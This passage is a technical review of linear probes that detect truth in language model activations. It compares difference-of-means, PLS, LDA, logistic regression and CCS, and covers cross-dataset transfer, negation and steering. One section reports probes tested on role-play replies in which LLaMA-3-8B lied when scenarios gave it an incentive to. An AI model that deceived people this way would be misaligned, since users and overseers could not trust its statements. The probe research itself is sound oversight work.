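Chemists have known a version of this since at least 2014, when *Partial least squares discriminant analysis* (Brereton and Lloyd, 2014) showed that, for two classes of equal size, classifying with one PLS component gives the same results as classifying by distance to the class centroids. Using all the components gives the same results as linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which uses the direction Σ⁻¹θ.

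Cho and colleagues list the raw centroid and one-component PLS as separate methods in separate tables, but the two methods' scores agree to three decimal places for all nine models. The paper does not comment on the agreement, and the explanation here is inferred from the derivation above and the matching numbers. The agreement also suggests that the activations were standardised before PLS, since otherwise GPT-2's one-component score should have been near 0.469. A standard PLS routine, scikit-learn's *sklearn.cross_decomposition.PLSRegression*, standardises by default.

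If the two methods are the same, the reported "PLS gain" comes from only seven of the eight PLS directions. Cho and colleagues find that projecting onto all eight improves on the raw centroid by 0.057 on average, and they present the raw centroid as a baseline with no supervised projection. But the raw centroid already uses the labels to find the first direction and projects onto it. Their main conclusion still holds, because the difference between the class means does separate held-out answers in the full activation space, but this is not evidence from a method independent of PLS.

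The additional directions can help by cancelling noise. Suppose one coordinate equals the truth value (1 or −1) plus a number that depends on the topic, and another equals the topic number alone. If the topic number has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to truth, the second coordinate has the same mean in both classes. The difference of means therefore gives it no weight, and the centroid rule uses only the first coordinate, reaching an AUROC of 0.92. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first would remove the topic number and separate the classes perfectly.

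PLS can find this. After choosing its first direction, it subtracts from every coordinate whatever the first projection predicts, then looks for covariance with the label in what remains. In the example, the remainder of the topic coordinate does vary with the label, so the next direction includes it. A trained probe can learn the same subtraction.

How much there is to cancel depends on the dataset. Cho and colleagues varied the number of PLS directions for Qwen2-7B on TruthfulQA, SciQ (science questions), FEVER (claims to verify) and CommonsenseQA. Going from one direction to eight raised the score from 0.842 to 0.924 on TruthfulQA but only from 0.948 to 0.954 on FEVER, and it lowered the score from 0.963 to 0.952 on SciQ and from 0.902 to 0.871 on CommonsenseQA. If one direction amounts to the raw centroid rule, that rule comes within 0.015 of the best PLS score on every dataset except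 TruthfulQA, the only one of the four where projection gives a large gain.

The main table has no raw-centroid scores for two further models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, because the study did not run that test on them. Their one-direction scores on TruthfulQA were 0.895 and 0.927, so by the same reasoning the centroid rule should score about 0.9 on them too.

On TruthfulQA, the score peaks at two to eight directions in all eleven models and then declines. GPT-2, for example, drops from 0.758 with three directions to 0.621 with 32. Cho and colleagues conclude that correctness occupies a subspace of two to eight dimensions. Brereton and Lloyd's result allows a more modest reading, in which changing the number of directions trades off between the centroid rule, which ignores correlations between coordinates, and LDA, which has to estimate all of them. On that reading, the best number of directions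 depends on the amount of data as well as on how the model represents truth.

### Why two averages can be enough

After Cho and colleagues projected the activations, a centroid rule based on the two class averages did about as well as logistic regression. With eight directions on Qwen2-7B, the centroid rule scored 0.913 and logistic regression 0.910. The centroid rule matched or beat logistic regression on eight of the nine models and trailed by 0.003 on the other.

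Their explanation is that correct and incorrect answers form two clouds of similar shape, one shifted relative to the other. If the spread is also similar in every direction, the centroid rule is already close to the best boundary, and more flexible classifiers have nothing further to find. Three tests on Qwen2-7B bear on this:

- LDA, which estimates one covariance matrix for both classes, scored 0.913, the same as the centroid rule. Correlations between the eight projected coordinates therefore hardly matter.
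- Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class, which allows a curved boundary. It scored 0.921, so the two clouds may differ slightly in shape.
- Using k-means to split each class into two or three groups, each with its own centroid, lowered the score to 0.886 and 0.897. If each class consisted of several distinct clusters, more centroids should have helped.

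Fold scores had standard deviations of about 0.04, so none of these differences is large. Cho and colleagues call the result with several centroids direct evidence that each class forms a single cluster, which seems too strong. Each smaller group has a less precise average, and k-means may split a class by topic, which would make the rule worse even if the class has some internal structure. The safer conclusion is that none of the more complicated rules brought a clear benefit. Other nonlinear methods, including nearest neighbours and a kernel support vector machine, also did not beat the centroid rule on any of the nine models.

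Averages also take less data to estimate than covariances. GPT-2's activations have 768 coordinates, so LDA has to estimate a covariance matrix with about 295,000 distinct entries from about 1,300 training answers. Qwen2-7B's matrix has 6.4 million. On the full activations, LDA did worse than the difference of means for every model, with scores from 0.549 for GPT-2 to 0.842 for Llama-3.2-3B. Cho and colleagues attribute this to LDA's sensitivity to differences in covariance between the classes. Estimation error is the more likely cause, because LDA does as well as the centroid rule when there are only eight coordinates and so only 36 covariance entries to estimate.

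Averages are not free of error either. Assume that the coordinates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, that the true class means lie δ apart, and that n labelled statements, half of them true, go into the two averages. In D dimensions, each coordinate of the estimated difference has an error variance of 4/n. Projecting onto the estimated direction instead of the correct one shrinks the gap between the classes from δ to about

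δ² / √(δ² + 4D/n)

standard deviations. With δ = 2 and 100 labels, eight dimensions give an AUROC of 0.91, close to the best possible 0.92, but 3,584 dimensions give only 0.59. Even 1,300 labels would raise that to no more than 0.77. Real activations are far more correlated than this, so the loss is smaller in practice, but the formula shows why a good projection helps even a rule as simple as the centroid.

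PLS itself needs labels to find the projection. Cho and colleagues take this into account by fitting both the eight directions and the classifier on the same small set of labels. For Qwen2-7B the results were:

| Labels | Projected centroid | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.638 | 0.636 |
| 25 | 0.780 | 0.785 |
| 50 | 0.827 | 0.825 |
| 100 | 0.869 | 0.865 |
| 200 | 0.893 | 0.878 |
| 400 | 0.907 | 0.894 |

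The two methods are indistinguishable up to 100 labels, after which the centroid rule leads by a little over 0.01. This is somewhat surprising, since the simpler rule might be expected to lead when labels are scarce and the trained one to catch up as they increase. With few labels, most of the error probably comes from the projection, which both methods share, so the choice of rule makes little difference.

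In a similar experiment on GPT-2, the centroid rule scored 0.60 with five examples per class, 0.69 with 25 and 0.78 with 200. Cho and colleagues describe the 0.69 as 89 per cent of full-data performance. That overstates the result, because a random ordering, which scores 0.5, would reach 64 per cent by the same calculation. With 25 examples per class, the rule's improvement over 0.5 is about two thirds of its improvement with 200.

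### Other datasets

A direction fitted on TruthfulQA works much less well on other datasets. The table below gives results from Cho and colleagues, who used a probe trained on five PLS directions rather than the centroid rule. The two methods score so similarly after projection that the results should apply to both. The last two columns average the scores on SciQ, CommonsenseQA and FEVER. Cho and colleagues trained the joint probe on three datasets and tested it on one left out.

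| Model | Tested on TruthfulQA | Trained on TruthfulQA, tested elsewhere | Trained jointly, tested elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2-Medium | 0.750 | 0.501 | 0.538 |
| GPT-2-Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
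| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |

The individual transfer scores are uncertain. Mistral-7B's had a standard deviation of about 0.20 between runs, so its 0.394 may not be a real reversal. For Qwen2-1.5B, the scores that Cho and colleagues list separately for each dataset average 0.647 rather than 0.532. But in every version of the analysis, the scores for transfer from TruthfulQA alone are far below the scores on TruthfulQA itself.

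The activations do contain the missing information, but the direction fails to transfer. When Cho and colleagues fitted a new probe with eight directions on each dataset, the instruction-tuned models scored 0.89 or higher on SciQ and FEVER and between 0.79 and 0.89 on CommonsenseQA.

The same holds for HaluEval, on which probes trained on TruthfulQA scored below chance. But HaluEval is an odd test of truth. For GPT-2, probes trained and tested on the same dataset reached 0.977 on HaluEval but only 0.579 on SciQ. Since GPT-2's activations barely separate right from wrong answers to science questions, they are unlikely to represent which HaluEval answers are fabricated. The probes probably detect some more superficial difference between the fabricated and correct answers. Cho and colleagues leave HaluEval out of their averages because its format differs so much from TruthfulQA's.

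Keeping fewer directions improves transfer somewhat. For Qwen2-7B, a probe on all 3,584 coordinates of the TruthfulQA activations scored 0.50 on SciQ, 0.47 on CommonsenseQA and 0.69 on FEVER. With five PLS directions, the scores were 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. For the instruction-tuned models, joint training helps far more than keeping fewer directions, although it requires labels from several datasets. The GPT-2 models gain almost nothing from joint training, perhaps because they are small or because they are not instruction-tuned. The study cannot separate these explanations, since all its models with fewer than a billion parameters are base models and all its larger ones are instruction-tuned.

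Averaging directions from several datasets should give a better estimate of the truth direction. Suppose each dataset's difference of means is the sum of a truth component of length 1, which all datasets share, and a component of length 3 that is specific to that dataset and perpendicular to the truth component and to the other datasets' components. One dataset's direction then has a cosine of 1/√(1 + 9), or 0.32, with the truth component. Averaging the directions from K datasets keeps the truth component at length 1 but shrinks the dataset-specific part to 3/√K, so the cosine rises to 0.50 with three datasets and 0.91 with 41. Collecting more statements from a single dataset would not help, because it would only measure that dataset's specific component more precisely.

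Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern at a larger scale in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*. They compared logistic regression with the difference of means on LLaMA-2-7B-chat, using the outputs of selected attention heads rather than the residual stream, and measured accuracy rather than AUROC. Trained on TruthfulQA, logistic regression classified 82 per cent of that dataset's test answers correctly, and the difference of means 77 per cent. On eight other datasets, the two methods averaged 54 and 51 per cent, barely better than guessing.

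They then trained on 41 datasets, from reading comprehension to arithmetic, and tested on the same eight datasets, whose task types were absent from the training data. Logistic regression reached 69 per cent accuracy and the difference of means reached 70. Accuracy generally rose with the number of training tasks, but ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800.

The near-chance results may exaggerate how poorly a projection learned from a single dataset transfers. Liu and colleagues classify an answer as correct when its projection is above zero, without adjusting that threshold for the new dataset. If all the new dataset's activations lie on one side of the threshold, accuracy will be about 50 per cent even if the projection ranks the answers well. AUROC would reveal the good ranking because it doesn't depend on a threshold. But Cho and colleagues report AUROC and still find poor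 transfer, so a misplaced threshold can't be the whole explanation.

Liu and colleagues found that logistic regression was clearly better than the difference of means, at 79 per cent against 72, when the training data included examples from the test dataset. On unfamiliar types of task the difference of means was slightly ahead, and with Mistral-7B it led by 5 points (77 against 72). Liu and colleagues suggest that the difference of means is less likely to fit accidental patterns in the training data because it involves no optimisation. This advantage evidently requires varied data, because when trained on TruthfulQA alone the difference of means transferred no better than logistic regression.

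### Asking the model instead

P(True) is the probability a model assigns to "Yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. It needs no labels and no access to activations. Cho and colleagues compared it with the projected centroid on Qwen2-7B, using 500 examples and the best number of PLS directions for each dataset.

| Dataset | P(True) | Projected centroid |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
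| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

The centroid rule works well on TruthfulQA, but P(True) is useless. In another of the study's tables, P(True) scores 0.64 for the same model and dataset, which is still poor. If a model has learned one of the misconceptions behind TruthfulQA's questions, it will rate it as true when prompted. CCS, another method that needs no truth labels, also does worse than a trained probe on these questions, by varying amounts.

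On the other three datasets, the centroid rule has little or no advantage, even though it uses labels from the same dataset it is tested on. The first version of the preprint concluded that the models' activations contain a signal of correctness that is missing from their outputs. The revised version limits this conclusion to questions built around misconceptions.

When a new dataset has no labels, the fair comparison for P(True) is with a probe trained on other data. Asking Qwen2-7B directly, with P(True), averages 0.936 on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, compared with 0.660 for the probe trained on TruthfulQA and 0.905 for the jointly trained probe. When Liu and colleagues asked an older model a similar question, its answers were 63 per cent accurate on the eight other datasets. That was well above the accuracy of probes trained only on TruthfulQA, but below that of probes trained on 41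 datasets.

### Answers the model wrote itself

All the scores so far are teacher-forced, because the datasets supplied the answers. Cho and colleagues also had Qwen2-7B write its own answers to 300 TruthfulQA questions. They marked these answers in two ways, by word overlap with the reference answers and by Qwen2-7B's own judgement. The two methods agreed so poorly that Cho and colleagues decided not to report an AUROC.

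Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because anyone can check the letter the model picks. On CommonsenseQA, the projected centroid scored 0.957 on 242 supplied answers and 0.688 on 199 answers the model chose. The lower score has a standard error of at least 0.04 because there are so few answers, but the drop is several times larger.

Part of the drop is probably because the model's own mistakes are harder to detect than the supplied wrong answers, many of which the model would never choose. When the model picks a wrong answer, it has usually given that answer a higher probability than the correct one, and its activations may well mark the answer as correct. The same difficulty would apply to P(True), so its 0.925 on supplied CommonsenseQA answers is also a poor guide to how well it would detect the model's own mistakes.

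## Difference-of-means probes on simple factual statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023, final version 2024) tested whether one direction in a model's activations separates true statements from false ones across topics and sentence forms. They used statements so simple that the models very likely knew whether they were true, whereas TruthfulQA's questions are deliberately hard. In the larger models, the difference of means classified the simple statements about as well as logistic regression. But a direction fitted only on affirmative statements can fail on statements containing "not", or even rank the false ones above the true ones.

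### Statements that differ in little besides truth

Each of Marks and Tegmark's main datasets follows one template on one topic. One is about which country a city is in ("The city of Baghdad is in China", false), another is about what Spanish words mean ("The Spanish word 'silla' means 'neighbor'", false), and two compare spelled-out numbers ("Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", false). Marks and Tegmark also negated the city and translation statements with "not", and joined city statements with "and" or "or". In the "and" statements, they made each part true independently with probability 1/√2, so that the whole statement was true half the time.

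The false statements about cities draw their countries with the same frequencies as the true ones, so a sentence ending in "China" is no more likely to be false than any other. The negated statements help to distinguish truth from probable wording. The correlation between a statement's truth and the probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to it is 0.85 for cities and 0.95 for translations, but −0.63 for negated cities and −0.89 for negated translations. Another dataset, "likely", contains text chosen without regard to truth that ends in either the most probable or the 100th most probable token.

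Marks and Tegmark used the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. To choose where to read the activations, they ran a model on a prompt ending in a true statement and copied the activation at one token and layer into a run on a matching false statement. If this shifted the model towards answering "TRUE", that activation influenced its answer. For the 13-billion-parameter model, they chose layer 15, at the punctuation that ends the statement. The procedure requires knowing which statement is true, so the choice of layer depended on labels even for the plots described next.

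### Plots whose axes need no labels

Principal component analysis (PCA) can reduce activations with thousands of dimensions to two so that they can be plotted. It subtracts the dataset's mean from every activation and finds the direction along which the activations vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest variance among those perpendicular to the first. The plot places each statement by its positions along these two directions and colours it by its label, which PCA does not use.

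When Marks and Tegmark plotted their main datasets this way for the 13- and 70-billion models, the true and false statements formed visibly separate groups. The reason is easiest to see in the variance itself. In a dataset with equal numbers of true and false statements, the variance along a unit vector a is

a·Σa + (a·θ)²/4

where Σ is the covariance within each class and θ is the difference of means, as before. The first term is the spread among statements with the same truth value, and the second comes from the distance between the two class means. PCA maximises the sum, so it finds truth only if the distance between the means adds more variance than other features do.

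Suppose the class means lie 4 units apart and the variance within each class is 1 in every direction but one. The variance along the truth direction is then 1 + 4²/4 = 5. If the remaining direction tracks an unrelated topic, truth is the first principal component when the topic's variance is 3 and the second when it is 9. With two topics of variance 9, truth no longer appears in a plot of the first two components, even though the truth direction still has an AUROC of 0.998.

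Using one template and topic per dataset keeps these other sources of variance small. Marks and Tegmark limited the numbers to between fifty-one and ninety-nine, because the size of the numbers dominated the first components when the range was wider. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the number comparisons grouped by surface features, such as whether they contained the word "eighty". The plots therefore show that truth is a large source of variation in controlled data, but not that someone without labels could find it in an arbitrary collection of text.

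Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, suggest that truth accounts for only a small share of the variance in activations when the data are more varied. They combined affirmative and negated statements on six topics, subtracted each topic's mean, and averaged the activations of true and false statements separately. The first two principal components of these averages explained more than 60 per cent of the variance in the averages, but only about 10 per cent of the variance in the raw activations. Averaging makes truth more prominent, but it requires labels.

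### When to correct for covariance

The mass-mean probe is σ(θ·x) in its plain form and σ(θ·Σ⁻¹x) with the covariance correction. Using the corrected form is equivalent to rescaling the activations so that each class spreads equally in all directions, then applying the plain form. Marks and Tegmark use the corrected form on held-out statements from the dataset that supplied the class means, and the plain form on every other dataset.

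The topic number example in the previous section shows why. Subtracting the topic coordinate removed noise from the truth coordinate. In a new dataset, the topic coordinate may vary for reasons that do not affect the truth coordinate, and subtracting it would then add noise. The plain difference of means does not subtract the topic coordinate, so it does worse on the original data but avoids adding that noise to the new data.

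Logistic regression has the same weakness, since it also learns to cancel the features that interfere with truth in its training data. Marks and Tegmark argue that the direction it finds may therefore differ from the one along which the model represents truth, even if it classifies the training data better. Whether this matters depends on how much the interfering features change between datasets.

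### Transfer between datasets

Marks and Tegmark fitted three kinds of probe (logistic regression, mass-mean and CCS) on each of several datasets and measured accuracy on all the others. For CCS, they paired each statement with its opposite, such as a statement about a city with its negation.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the mass-mean probe did worse than the other two. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, the three were about equal and transferred well. When fitted on both "larger than" and "smaller than" number comparisons, all three probes classified more than 95 per cent of the Spanish translations correctly in both larger models. Numbers and Spanish vocabulary have little in common, so a direction that works for both is unlikely to be specific to one topic.

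The largest model, with 70 billion parameters, was an exception, because the mass-mean probe did poorly in it when fitted on city statements and their negations. Marks and Tegmark could not explain why. The trend with model size is also based on only three models from one family.

Adding opposite statements to the training data generally improved accuracy. Fitting on negated as well as affirmative city statements helped mainly on the negated translations. Adding "smaller than" to "larger than" statements also helped on the other datasets, although none of those compares numbers. A likely reason is that some features correlate positively with truth in one dataset and negatively in the opposite one. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, and a statement that Beijing is in China is true, while its negation is false. In a balanced mixture, the association doesn't predict truth,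 so it cancels out in the difference of means.

Probes fitted on the "likely" dataset classified some datasets well, including the Spanish translations, where the true statements are nearly always the more probable text. They scored below chance on datasets where true statements tend to be less probable than false ones. The other probes must therefore be picking up more than how plausible the text is.

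### Changing the model's answer

A direction can separate true from false statements without affecting what the model does. To test for an effect, Marks and Tegmark showed the models a few labelled examples, then had them label statements about Spanish translations "TRUE" or "FALSE". While the model was processing each statement, they changed its activations by adding a vector along the probe's direction if the statement was false and subtracting it if the statement was true. They report the resulting change in the model's answers as a fraction of the normal difference between its answers to true and false statements. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it normally does true ones.

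The table shows the results for false statements.

| Probe fitted on | 13B: logistic regression | 13B: mass-mean | 13B: CCS | 70B: logistic regression | 70B: mass-mean | 70B: CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | – | 0.55 | 0.58 | – |
| Cities and negations | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Larger than | 0.28 | 0.71 | – | 0.61 | 0.67 | – |
| Larger and smaller than | 0.07 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
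| Likely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | – | 0.18 | 0.68 | – |

For false statements, the mass-mean direction had the largest effect in every row. For true statements, it also had the largest effect throughout the 13-billion-parameter model, but in the 70-billion-parameter model all the truth probes had effects close to 1, and logistic regression sometimes had a larger effect than mass-mean. Marks and Tegmark conclude that the difference of means finds directions that are more causally involved in the model's answers.

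The way they set the size of the change complicates this conclusion. They scale each vector so that, according to the probe, adding it turns the average false statement into the average true one. For a probe with weights w, the added vector is then

(w·θ / ‖w‖²) w

which is the projection of the difference of means θ onto the probe's direction. Its length is ‖θ‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between w and θ. The mass-mean vector is θ itself, so it is always at least as long as the others. A logistic regression direction at 60 degrees to θ would produce a vector half as long. Some of the large advantage in the 13-billion model may therefore come from a bigger change rather than a better direction, and a comparison with vectors of equal length would be needed to tell.

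The last row gives a second reason for caution, because the difference of means between likely and unlikely text changed the answers almost as much as the truth directions did, even though it predicts truth poorly. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because true translations are also probable text. Adding θ shifts everything that differs between the two class means, so we can't conclude from the changed answers that truth caused the change.

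### Why negation can reverse the rule

In the plots for the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false city statements separate in one direction in early layers, and their negations separate in the opposite direction. The two directions become perpendicular in later layers and line up in still deeper ones.

Bürger and colleagues explain the failure on negated statements with two directions. Write τ = 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p = 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. They approximate the activation of a statement in dataset i, which contains either affirmative or negated statements on one topic, as

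x ≈ μ_i + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ_i is the dataset's mean activation. The general truth direction t_G points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. The polarity-sensitive direction t_P does the same for affirmative statements but points from true to false for negated ones. Both vectors come from fitting the approximation by least squares, which requires labels for truth and negation.

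If the data are balanced, the solution can be written in terms of class means. Let θ_A be the difference of means among affirmative statements and θ_N the one among negated statements. Then

t_G = (θ_A + θ_N)/4 and t_P = (θ_A − θ_N)/4

A rule fitted on affirmative statements uses the direction θ_A. Along that direction, the distance between true and false negated statements is proportional to

θ_A·θ_N = 4(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²)

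so the result depends on which of the two vectors is longer. If t_G is longer, the rule still ranks negated statements in the right order. If the vectors are equally long, it cannot separate them. If t_P is longer, it ranks them backwards.

For example, let t_G = (1,0) and t_P = (0,2), and set the topic means to zero. The four kinds of statement then lie at these points:

| Statement | Position | Squared distance to affirmative true centroid | Squared distance to affirmative false centroid | Verdict |
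|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative, true | (1,2) | 0 | 20 | True |
| Affirmative, false | (−1,−2) | 20 | 0 | False |
| Negated, true | (1,−2) | 16 | 4 | False |
| Negated, false | (−1,2) | 4 | 16 | True |

The centroid rule fitted on affirmative statements alone classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Including the negated statements when computing the centroids moves them to (1,0) and (−1,0), and the rule then classifies all four statements correctly. If t_G were instead (2,0) and t_P were (0,1), the rule fitted on affirmative statements alone would classify the true negated statement correctly, because that statement would be at (2,−1), at squared distance 4 from the true centroid and 16 from the false one.

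In LLaMA-3-8B, Bürger and colleagues found that t_G had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative and negated statements from held-out topics. t_P had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found similar pairs of directions in models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Mistral families. Statements joined by "and" or "or" and statements translated into German added no third direction of comparable importance.

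The best threshold along t_G differs slightly between affirmative and negated statements, so Bürger and colleagues built a classifier called TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction). It first finds t_G, then uses logistic regression to find a direction that distinguishes affirmative from negated statements regardless of truth. A second logistic regression classifies a statement as true or false from its positions along these two directions. The second direction, which is different from t_P, is used only to shift the threshold.

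They compared TTPD with three other methods, fitting all four on both affirmative and negated statements. They tested the methods on topics left out of the fitting and on replies LLaMA-3-8B wrote in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent answering a buyer's question about termites.

| Method | Unseen topics, accuracy | Role-play replies, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9 ± 0.2% | 93.8 ± 1.5% |
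| Logistic regression | 94.6 ± 0.7% | 79 ± 8% |
| Mass-mean, with a fitted threshold | 92.2 ± 0.4% | 90.5 ± 1.5% |
| CCS | 84.8 ± 6.4% | 73 ± 12% |

The mass-mean probe is only two or three points behind TTPD, probably because the two methods use the same truth direction when the data are balanced. In that case, the difference of means over all the statements is (θ_A + θ_N)/2, which equals 2t_G, and TTPD's advantage comes from adjusting the threshold. The centroid rule therefore mainly needs a balanced training set, rather than a new kind of probe, to handle negation.

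Logistic regression did slightly better on unseen topics but much worse on the role-play replies. Its direction had an AUROC of only about 0.86 on those replies, compared with nearly 1 for t_G, so a better threshold would not have closed the gap. But the test was small, with 49 clear lies and 55 clearly truthful replies, which one of the researchers sorted by hand. Most of the lies came from scenarios that gave the model a reason to lie, so a probe could do well by detecting the incentive. Only six honest replies came from such scenarios. The mass-mean probe classified all six correctly, and TTPD classified 82 per cent of them correctly on average. These results are encouraging, but six replies are too few to establish that the probes detect lies rather than the incentive to lie.

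Thresholds remained a problem for TTPD on unseen topics. When fitted without the city statements, TTPD misclassified about 200 of them, all false statements that it labelled true, even though the true and false city statements separated perfectly along t_G.

### Later tests of the two directions

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the test on city statements at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using logistic regression. From layer 4 onwards, probes fitted on affirmative statements scored almost perfectly on other affirmative statements. On negated statements, their AUROC was close to 0 between layers 4 and 10 but recovered in the middle layers.

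The lengths of the two vectors change accordingly. At layer 7, t_P explains about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues used in the closely related LLaMA-3-8B, each explains about a third. After that, t_G's share grows as t_P's shrinks. This matches the sequence the formula predicts, from reversal through no separation to successful transfer, and the rotation in the 2023 plots. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general property of how models represent truth. Anyone fitting a centroid rule on affirmative statements can avoid much of the problem by reading a later layer, but needs some negated statements to find out which layers are late enough.

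Probes transferred well between topics in some tests. At layer 25, a probe fitted on one-step sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on city statements, their negations and pairs of them joined by "and". This is strong evidence for a direction that is not tied to one subject. The transfer did not extend to statements that require several steps. For "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities, a probe fitted on the same kind of statement reached 0.82, but one fitted on lists of two cities reached only 0.57. Longer lists also make longer sentences, so difficulty may not be the only cause of the lower score.

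The wording around a statement also affects the fitted direction. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before the city statements, the fitted directions became almost perpendicular to those fitted without the question. A centroid rule should therefore use the same prompt for fitting and testing.

Other studies disagree about how well a truth direction generalizes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* finds that probes fitted on simple statements also work on logical combinations and question answering. It also finds that not every model has a consistent truth direction, and that more capable models have clearer ones, especially when statements contain negations. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, find that linear classifiers fitted on different tasks have little similarity and transfer poorly. Their classifiers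 predict whether an answer the model generates is correct, not whether a statement supplied to it is true, which may explain part of the disagreement.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one possible explanation of why a model would develop such a direction, based on a one-layer transformer trained on artificial text. In that text, true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so recognising whether the earlier statements were true helps to predict what follows. The network first memorised individual facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly. The paper also reports supporting evidence from pretrained language models, but this does not establish that large models learn the direction in the same way.

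### The difference of means in 2026

In January 2026, *How Context Shapes Truth* compared four kinds of supervised probe on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Logistic regression and a linear support vector machine, which looks for the boundary with the widest margin, had the highest accuracies. The mass-mean probe had "reasonable" accuracy, and a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network that can learn curved boundaries, did worse than logistic regression and the support vector machine.

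The comparison used harder material than city names, including political and scientific claims, film plots and legal texts. It also used activations from just before the model began its answer, after it had been told whether to support or reject a claim. The ranking of the methods is therefore not a direct check of the 2023 results. Training and test statements came from the same dataset, which should favor a trained probe. Like the 2023 results, the comparison gives no sign that a more flexible classifier is needed.

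Researchers still use the difference of means mainly as a check on other probes. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the mass-mean probe to test whether its conclusions depend on the choice of probe. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) compares logistic regression on medical questions with a difference-of-means probe whose threshold is halfway between the two projected class means. The difference of means has no penalty on large weights, so the comparison helps show whether that penalty improves or worsens the logistic regression probe.

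## Contrast-Consistent Search against principal components and random directions

Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), the method of Burns and colleagues, needs only pairs of opposite answers, whereas the difference of means requires a true/false label for every statement. Averaged over five language models, CCS classified 71.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 67.2 per cent for asking the models directly and 83.7 per cent for logistic regression with labels. But simpler ways of choosing a direction from the same pairs do almost as well, and even a random direction often scores well above 50 per cent. Most of the success of CCS therefore seems to come from the pairs rather than from how it trains its probe.

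### How CCS trains a probe

CCS starts from contrast pairs, the "Yes" and "No" versions of each question. It subtracts each group's mean activation to remove the average effect of the last word, giving x⁺ for "Yes" and x⁻ for "No". It also rescales each group by the average length of its activation vectors, which Burns and colleagues consider less important.

A linear probe then assigns each half of the pair a probability of being true:

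p⁺ = σ(θ·x⁺ + b) and p⁻ = σ(θ·x⁻ + b)

Exactly one of the two answers is right, so the probabilities should add up to 1. The consistency loss penalises any departure from this:

L_consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

A probe could satisfy this requirement by assigning 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss discourages that by pushing the smaller of the two probabilities towards zero:

L_confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

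CCS minimises the sum of the consistency and confidence losses, averaged over all pairs. If the probe gives p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3, the consistency loss is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.3² = 0.09, for a total of 0.10. Assigning 0.5 to both halves gives a total of 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, and assigning 0 to both gives 1 + 0 = 1. The total is zero only when one half gets probability 1 and the other gets 0.

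To answer the question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, the two estimates of the probability that "Yes" is right. Here the average is (0.8 + 0.7)/2 = 0.75, so the answer is "Yes". But a probe that gave p⁺ = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.8 would have the same loss, 0.10, and would answer "No". Minimising the loss therefore cannot determine which end of the direction means true.

Training starts from a random weight vector of length one and adjusts it by gradient descent for 1,000 passes over the data. Burns and colleagues repeat this from ten random starts and keep the probe with the lowest loss, which also requires no labels.

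### The 2022 results

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, including film reviews, news topics, story endings and common-sense questions. They took up to 1,000 examples from each dataset, with equal numbers for each answer, and wrote about nine differently worded prompts per dataset. They trained CCS on 60 per cent of the examples and tested it on the rest.

For comparison, they asked each model directly and took the answer it gave the higher probability. Models often give one answer a higher probability regardless of the question, so they shifted the threshold until each answer was chosen half the time. This is "calibrated zero-shot" in the table, which also includes a simpler label-free method based on principal components, explained in the next part. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

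| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Top principal component | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean of the five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |
| T0 | 90.5 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 90.5 |

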